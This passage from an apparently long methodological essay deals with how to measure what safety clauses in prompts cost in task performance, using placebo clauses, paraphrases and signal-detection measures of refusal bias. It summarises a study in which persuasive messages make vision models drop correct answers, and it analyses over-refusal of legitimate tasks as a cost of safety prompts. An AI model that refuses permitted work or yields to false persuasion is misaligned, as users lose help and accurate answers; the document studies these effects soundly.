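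The real feedback and the content-free placebo produced different outcomes in only six cases, two in favour of the feedback and four against. The study had required a net advantage of five cases before crediting the content, so it reported no confirmed benefit. The sample is too small to show either that the content helped or that the two prompts were equivalent.

An early version of the content-free placebo mistakenly removed the programming problem along with the error information, and replaced them with a generic prompt and a made-up function name. Any real feedback would have looked useful compared with a prompt that didn't state the problem. A small pilot exposed the mistake, and the main run used a corrected placebo. Templates that insert a safety clause could fail similarly, for example by overwriting a formatting rule in only one arm. Reading a few complete prompts from every arm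 before starting the scored runs can catch such mistakes.

### Random text in place of examples

Few-shot prompts include solved examples before the question, which makes them much longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* tests the idea that examples harm a model by disturbing its internal representation of the question. If that were right, models whose internal states changed more should benefit less from examples.

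The experiment covered 12 open-weight models and two classification tasks, one on news and one on Ukrainian court decisions. The paper measures how much examples shift a model's internal states, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity between the states with and without the examples. It then replaces the examples with random text of the same length and subtracts the shift this causes. The remainder is meant to be the shift due to the examples' content.

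The paper reports that, across the ten models with usable answers on the news task, the gain in accuracy from examples had a correlation of 0.20 with the total shift and 0.65 (p = 0.043) with the content part. Models whose internal states changed more because of the examples' content therefore tended to gain more accuracy, the opposite of what the disturbance theory predicts.

The control probably contributed less to this result than the two figures suggest. The correlation with total shift was already positive, so it contradicted the theory's prediction before the control was applied. The figures also don't seem comparable. The 0.65 is a rank correlation, and the values in the paper's table give a rank correlation of about 0.41 for the total shift. With an ordinary correlation, the same values give 0.37 for the total shift and 0.42 for the content part, so removing the length effect barely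 changes the correlation. With ten models, none of these differences is reliable.

The effect of length, measured with random text, varies greatly between models, from 11% to 79% of the total shift in the paper's table. An average across models would be a poor correction for any one of them. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, but only three of the 12 models are above 40%.

These shares describe changes in internal states, so they can't show how much of a change in accuracy came from length. They are also harder to interpret than differences in score, because random text and real examples may move the internal state in different directions, and subtracting one distance from the other doesn't account for this.

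The harm in the paper's example is also small. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.3% to 55.9% on the news task when given examples, which is five fewer correct answers out of 204. Blocking its attention to the examples raised accuracy to 59.3%, or seven more correct answers. This is some evidence that the examples themselves did harm, but two runs with identical prompts can differ by as much.

### One false claim, argued four ways

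Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested whether text can make a model abandon a correct answer about a picture. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions and kept the 920 that all 11 models answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a particular wrong answer. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

Initial accuracy was 100% because of how the questions were selected, as with SustainScore, so it could only fall. Replacing the argument with a neutral paragraph is a suitable control because it still adds text and prompts a second answer, but makes no false claim about the picture.

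Comparing the four types of argument also gives a rough upper limit on these incidental effects. GPT-4o kept 87.4% of its correct answers after an emotional argument but only 26.4% after a message that just repeated the false claim. If the emotional argument didn't improve its answers, then selection, rerunning the question and adding that much text together lowered the share it kept by at most 12.6 points. These effects are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 73.6-point loss after repetition, unless the shorter or blunter wording had a large incidental effect of its own.

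The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct for four of the models.

| Model | Repetition | Logical argument | Appeal to expertise | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |

If tested with repetition alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash would look much harder to mislead than GPT-4o. With the logical argument, GPT-4o is harder to mislead, by 69 points. The messages give different reasons for believing the false claim, so they aren't paraphrases, and the spread in results overstates the effect of wording.

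*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* uses two of the three controls, a length-matched baseline and five paraphrases, but it studies persuasion rather than the cost of a safety clause.

### Two safety instructions without a placebo

None of these experiments combines placebos, paraphrases and random positions to measure what a safety clause costs. The most direct evidence among them comes from a smaller test in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, where Zhu added two safety instructions to the executor's prompt: to treat other agents' recommendations as evidence without authority, and to check the policy's conditions before choosing an action.

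| Instruction | Fall in violations, points | Fall in benign tasks completed, points | 95% interval for the fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat recommendations as evidence only | 9.4 | 17.7 | 13.5 to 21.9 |
| Check the policy's conditions first | 8.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 to 13.5 |

Zhu tested each instruction on the same 192 recommendations and compared it with a fresh run of the original prompt. The falls are too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs. But the comparison prompt contained no extra text, so the test had no placebo instruction, and Zhu designed it after seeing earlier results. The message placebo from the main experiment can't fill this gap, because it measures the effect of sending an executor an uninformative message, not the effect of adding another instruction to its prompt.

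The two instructions can still be compared with each other. They lowered scores by 17.7 and 8.9 points, a gap of 8.8. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 2.5 to 15 points. Effects that the instructions share, such as the effect of adding an extra order, should cancel out in this comparison. The gap therefore probably reflects what the instructions ask for, although their length and wording may also contribute.

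The gap also has a plausible explanation. In the main experiment, the executor's completion rate on benign tasks was about 40 points higher when it received the real message than when it received none. An instruction to give such messages less weight could easily lose some of that benefit, while an instruction to check the policy still lets the executor follow good advice.

The comparison does much less to explain the 8.9-point loss that both instructions caused. Explaining that shared loss would require a neutral instruction, such as the harpsichord check.

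## What does the difference between a safety clause and its placebo identify?

Suppose someone repeats Zhu's test with a harpsichord check as the placebo, and the executor's completion rate on benign tasks is 6 points lower with the safety instruction than with the harpsichord one. Whether those 6 points measure the loss caused by the safety content depends on assumptions about the two texts, and more runs can't make up for a false assumption.

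Let Y(z, b) be the average score with a clause in the prompt. Here z is 1 if the clause has safety content and 0 if it doesn't, and b stands for everything else about the text, such as its length, format and tone. The safety clause scores S = Y(1, b<sub>S</sub>) and the placebo scores P = Y(0, b<sub>P</sub>). Now imagine a text exactly like the safety clause but without the safety content, which would score Y(0, b<sub>S</sub>). Then

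P − S = [Y(0, b<sub>S</sub>) − Y(1, b<sub>S</sub>)] + [Y(0, b<sub>P</sub>) − Y(0, b<sub>S</sub>)].

The first bracket is the effect of the safety content. The second is the difference between the real placebo and the imaginary text, which must be zero for P − S to measure only the effect of the safety content.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The placebo has to reproduce the clause's incidental effects. Suppose a safety clause has "NEVER" in capitals, its placebo has "never" in lower case, and the model scores 3 points lower with the clause than with the placebo. If capitals alone lower the score by 1 point, the safety content accounts for only 2 of those points. Details this small do affect some models, as Webson and Pavlick found when they removed stray punctuation from their irrelevant prompts.

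The incidental effects and the effect of the content also have to be additive. In a made-up example, the score is 80% with no clause, and the experimenter tests a short and a long version of the same rule.

| Version of the rule | Placebo, % | Safety clause, % | P − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| Ten sentences | 75 | 74 | 1 |

The long text makes the model fail some difficult tasks whether or not it mentions safety. The safety rule would have made the model refuse several of those tasks anyway, so these refusals don't add to the number of failures. The residual of 1 point correctly describes what the safety content adds to a text of that length, but it doesn't mean that the rule lowers performance by 1 point at every length. When the text is shortened, the residual rises to 4 points.

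The remaining assumption is that the texts don't differ in any other way, including in what else they convey. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) describes a voting experiment that violated this assumption. To test whether appeals to ethnic or community identity raise turnout, the researchers compared such an appeal with a text that encouraged recycling. Only the identity appeal asked people to vote or reminded them of the month of the election, so the comparison can't show how much of the appeal's effect came from identity.

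Readers can also infer things a text doesn't state. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) found, in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, that calling a country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. A model given a warning about harm might infer that its users are anonymous strangers, some of them malicious, which a placebo check for harpsichords wouldn't suggest. Some of the extra refusals would then come from this guess about the users.

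Dafoe and colleagues tested possible remedies on people. Asking them to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the background details did, but only for those details and closely related ones. An experimenter could therefore add "The users are nurses at this hospital" to both arms. That should reduce differences in what the model infers about its users, but perhaps not in whether it treats the prompt as a test.

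### Why random assignment isn't enough

Safety content is what Fong and Grimmer call a latent treatment, a feature that an experimenter can change only by changing the text that contains it. Randomly assigning texts to readers, or giving every task both clauses, makes the groups of readers or tasks comparable but doesn't make the texts comparable.

They show this with a made-up example in which negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 points on average. Each voter sees a randomly chosen advertisement, but comparing average turnout between voters who saw a negative advertisement and those who saw another kind gives a drop of 10.7 points. The estimate is off because negative advertisements also differ from the others in how often they focus on policy, which affects turnout and which the researcher hasn't measured.

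The simple comparison is correct if the unmeasured features are unrelated to the treatment or have no effect on the outcome. Neither assumption is easy to defend when each arm has only one text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed text experiments published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text per arm, and in 66% another feature of the text could have confounded the result.

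Some researchers recommend using many versions of each text. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of a statement about past US commitments to the territory. The statement raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.7 points in a replication. Many versions mentioned dates in the 1980s and 1990s, which might have affected readers in their own right. Because only some versions contained such dates, the researchers could adjust for them, which lowered the estimates to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With only one version, they would have needed a new experiment to address this concern.

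A paraphrase ensemble offers the same protection, as long as enough of its wordings differ in the feature that a critic later questions.

The experimenter can also run a placebo test, a social science method that is different from a placebo clause. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, define it as a check for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. For example, the experimenter could ask the model in each arm who its users probably are. Different answers would suggest that the two texts convey different background information. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that they convey the same information, because a model's reports don't always match what influences its behaviour, as Ren and colleagues found with simulated users.

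### What the residual contains

Even if all the assumptions hold, the residual combines several effects that a developer would want to treat differently.

| What lowers the score | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Refusals of legitimate tasks | Refusal rates with the safety clause and with the placebo, on the same tasks |
| Slower or more cautious work | The residual under the normal limit on steps and under a much higher one |
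| Steps the rule rightly forbids | The residual on tasks that require such a step and on tasks that don't |
| Reactions to alarming words | The score with neutral filler and with the topic-matched placebo |

Sorting the outputs by type shows how much of the residual is due to refusals. If every run ends in a solution, a refusal, a question to the user or a failed attempt, the shares of the four outcomes add up to 100%, so the residual equals the combined rise in refusals, questions and failed attempts. For example, if refusals rise by 3 points, questions rise by 1 and failed attempts fall by 1, the residual is 3 points. Failed attempts may have fallen because the model refused some tasks it would have got wrong anyway. Those refusals don't lower the score, so it helps to count separately the refused tasks that the model solved with the placebo.

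An agent that reconsiders every action may run out of steps before it finishes. If raising the step limit in both arms cuts the residual from 4 points to 1, about 3 points came from the agent running out of steps. The developer may still care about those points, since extra steps take time and money. Tasks where the agent stops to ask the user a question need a different test, because a benchmark with no user to answer counts even a sensible question as a failure. Adding a simulated user who answers in both arms would show how many of those tasks the model can go on to solve.

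Some losses occur because the agent correctly follows the safety clause. Suppose a benchmark task is to free up disk space, and the expected solution deletes old backups without asking. If the clause requires confirmation before deleting anything, the agent stops and the benchmark records a failure. Raters should identify such tasks before any scored run by comparing each task with the clause. The experimenter can then report these tasks separately or rewrite them so that a permitted solution also passes.

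The topic-matched placebo has the safety clause's vocabulary without its prohibition, so comparing it with neutral filler measures the model's reaction to alarming words. Suppose the model scores 79% with neutral filler, 78% with the topic-matched placebo, 77% with the neutral instruction and 73% with the safety clause. The vocabulary then lowers the score by 1 point when it appears in a description. If it has the same effect in an order, it accounts for 1 of the 4 points between the neutral instruction and the safety clause. Testing safety clauses that avoid words like "harm" and "illegal" helps check that assumption.

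The four effects in the table don't add up to the residual because they overlap. Refusals, slow work and forbidden steps are ways the model can fail a task, while alarming words are a possible cause of the failure. A refusal caused by alarming words therefore counts under two of the effects.

A more systematic approach is to vary several features of the clause independently. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes texts as combinations of yes-or-no features and estimates the average effect of each feature over combinations of the others. With three features (a prohibition, an instruction to check first and alarming vocabulary), an experimenter would need eight kinds of clause to cover every combination. Prohibitions without alarming vocabulary are awkward to write, though, because a rule against harm has to refer to harm somehow.

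### Does a safety prompt change judgement or readiness to refuse?

The part due to refusals can be divided further into a greater readiness to refuse and a weaker ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* measures both with signal detection theory.

The experiment used eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, isolating untrusted sources, offering safe partial help, and transforming or classifying text. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones specified when to apply it, and the clearest also included a fallback for other or uncertain cases. Each combination of family and clarity level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

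The researchers tested 13 models. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests with every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 of these requests because of cost, so their individual results are much less certain.

Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA (for "false alarm") the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

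d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. The criterion, c, measures its reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If it becomes readier to refuse, both percentages rise and c falls, but d′ can stay the same.

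The table shows the averages for each level of clarity. The last two columns are refusal rates calculated from the average d′ and c, to give a sense of scale.

| Clarity | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused, % | Safe requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75 | 4.6 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77 | 5.4 |
| Explicit with fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80 | 5.8 |

Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse (lower c) but hardly changed how well they distinguished safe from unsafe requests (d′). The change in c was statistically significant, but the change in d′ was not (p = 0.136). In 12 of the 13 models, c was lower with a fallback than with a vague prompt. The calculated refusal rate rises by about 5 percentage points for unsafe requests and 1.2 points for safe ones.

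The prompt's priority mattered more than its clarity. Average c was 0.302 for the Refuse family and 0.553 for the Answer family, and it was lower with the Refuse prompts in all 13 models. The family also had some effect on d′, which was 2.46 with the Answer prompts and 2.25 with the Evidence prompts, but this effect varied more between models.

If a safety clause works the same way, much of the rise in refusals of legitimate tasks comes from a stricter threshold. With a milder clause, the model might accept some of those tasks, but it would probably also refuse fewer unsafe requests.

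### Is it clarity or length?

The clearer prompts were also longer. Refuse prompts averaged about 5 words when vague and 34 with a fallback, and Answer prompts went from about 9 to 32. The study had no filler arm, so length could partly explain the fall in c from 0.506 to 0.363.

The paper prints all 72 prompts in an appendix, so we can check whether length explains the differences between families. Across the three levels of clarity, Refuse prompts average about 19 words and Answer prompts about 22. If extra length made models more likely to refuse, they would refuse slightly more with the Answer prompts, but they refuse considerably less. Length therefore can't explain the difference of 0.25 in c between these families, which probably comes from what the prompts ask for.

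This is good evidence that meaning can change c more than the difference between vague and clear prompts did. But it doesn't show that meaning caused the effect of clarity, because the clearer prompts within each family are also longer. Values of c for each family at each level of clarity would help, but the paper doesn't report them. For example, explicit Answer prompts tell the model not to refuse without good reason, so if models refused more readily with those than with vague Answer prompts, length would be a plausible cause.

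Clearer prompts also contain more safety content in some families. A vague Evidence prompt says only "Base your answer on sufficient information." Two of the three Evidence prompts with a fallback also tell the model to refuse clearly harmful or unsafe requests. So "clarity" here combines precision, length and extra safety instructions. The paper's example of a fallback is refusing by default when unsure, but all three Refuse prompts with a fallback tell the model to ask a clarifying question if the intent is unclear.

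Neutral instructions of about 5, 19 and 34 words would test whether length alone changes c. The three wordings of each prompt could have shown how much c varies between paraphrases, but the analysis pools them.

The study also recorded responses other than refusals. Direct compliance fell from 46.0% of responses with vague prompts to 41.0% with prompts that included a fallback. Refusals rose by 2.9 points, clarifying questions by 0.7, and other responses by 1.4. These figures combine safe requests, harmful requests and conflicting instructions, so the 5-point fall doesn't measure the loss of help on safe requests. It does show that counting only refusals can miss a substantial part of a change in behaviour.

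Questions are especially easy to miss because d′ and c count them as non-refusals. They made up 47.4% of responses under the Clarify prompts, compared with 32.3% under the other families. On a benchmark where nobody answers questions, many of those responses would fail without raising the refusal rate.

The finer categories are not very reliable. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, made the initial classifications from the response alone. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the final automated label on 72 of them. The automated label matched 18 of the rater's 21 refusals but only 5 of the 27 responses the rater considered safe partial help. Some of those disagreements may be the rater's mistakes, but an experimenter who wants to split a residual this way should check the labels more thoroughly.

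### When matching removes part of the treatment

The appendix also shows why a placebo can match a clause too closely. A prompt that says when to refuse, when to answer and what to do in between needs more words than "Be safety-first when responding." The extra length comes partly from the rule's added detail, so subtracting the effect of that length also removes part of the rule's own effect, a mistake known as over-control.

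In their discussion of negative advertisements, Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for an advertisement's tone. An unpleasant tone is largely a consequence of attacking an opponent, so they count it as part of the treatment. Adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make a related distinction between natural and isolated effects. The natural effect of humour in a film script includes the effect of the optimism that often comes with it. The isolated effect holds the rest of the text to the same distribution whether or not the humour is there. In the notation used above, with Y as the outcome and z as the presence of the feature, it is

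E[Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)], with b drawn from one distribution for both arms.

A paired placebo design is meant to estimate the isolated effect, with b drawn from the forms that safety clauses take and the sign reversed so that a loss is positive. This requires overlap, meaning that each of those forms could also occur without the safety content. Overlap is plausible for a 40-word check, because the harpsichord instruction has almost the same form. It's much less plausible for a long policy whose exceptions, definitions and worked examples of attacks all exist because of its subject.

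Matching texts on more features also involves a trade-off. A more detailed description of the rest of the text leaves out fewer possible confounders, but it may reveal whether the feature is present, which leaves few comparable texts (poor overlap). Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. As they described the rest of each review with more categories of words, overlap got worse but the estimates moved closer to the truth. In real Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, however, all of their estimates of the isolated effect had intervals that included both zero and the effect found in a clinical trial.

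Someone writing a placebo faces the same trade-off, because the more closely it matches the safety clause, the more likely it is to hint at caution. Only the clause itself matches in every respect, and using it as the placebo makes the residual zero by construction.

Suppose a 400-word safety policy lowers the score by 3 points and a 400-word placebo lowers it by 2. If nobody can state the policy in fewer words, adopting it lowers the score by the full 3 points, and the 1-point difference between policy and placebo leaves out 2 points of unavoidable loss. If an editor can state the policy in 150 words, much of that 2-point loss may be avoidable. Testing the 150-word version would show how much, once someone has checked that both versions require the same decisions.

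Telling the model to check first raises the same problem. Subtracting the harpsichord placebo's effect removes the general effect of making a check, while subtracting neutral filler's effect leaves it in the residual. But a rule that tells the model to check for harm can't work without a check. Both residuals are therefore useful, and a report that gives only one should say whether it includes the effect of checking.

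### Which difference answers the question?

A developer deciding whether to add a particular clause to a particular prompt needs only the total difference, N − S, because a failed task affects users the same way whether the clause's meaning or its length caused the failure. The same applies to choosing between two safety clauses, as long as the developer also compares how well each protects against misuse.

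This differs from most research on the effects of texts. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) use the example of an instructor who wants her course description to attract more students. They argue that comparing two exact descriptions wouldn't help much, because almost no description appears in more than one course and nobody would want every course to use the same one. She needs to know which features of a description matter. But a system prompt goes into every call, so a developer can compare two exact texts on thousands of tasks and use the better one.

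An automatic prompt optimiser, which generates many prompts and keeps the best-scoring ones, also works with total differences. If it scores candidates only on legitimate tasks, the scoring favours weakening or deleting any safety clause that lowers the score, even when the loss comes entirely from a clumsy format. Including unsafe requests in the score corrects this. Using the residual instead would hide losses that a better format could avoid.

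The residual is necessary for a causal claim such as "telling a model to consider safety makes it worse at programming." Suppose the total difference is 3 points, but the residual against a well-matched neutral instruction is close to zero, with a narrow interval. Adding the clause still lowers performance by 3 points, but the experiment gives no reason to think that safety and programming performance conflict. The two parts can also cancel out, as they did in İşcan's experiment with feedback on failed programs. Adding the safety clause then leaves performance the same as with the current prompt, even though the clause's safety content lowers it.

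Developers can also use the residual when they can't change the rule. Wibisono and Wang separate what someone can modify in a text from what they can't, as with an instructor who can make a statistics course sound livelier but can't turn it into organic chemistry. A company's lawyers may likewise insist on a rule but let the developer choose its wording and position. A large N − P gives the developer a reason to try a shorter version or a different format. If most of the loss is in P − S and stays about the same across wordings, further rewriting probably won't recover much, and the developer would have to ask for a narrower rule or accept the loss.
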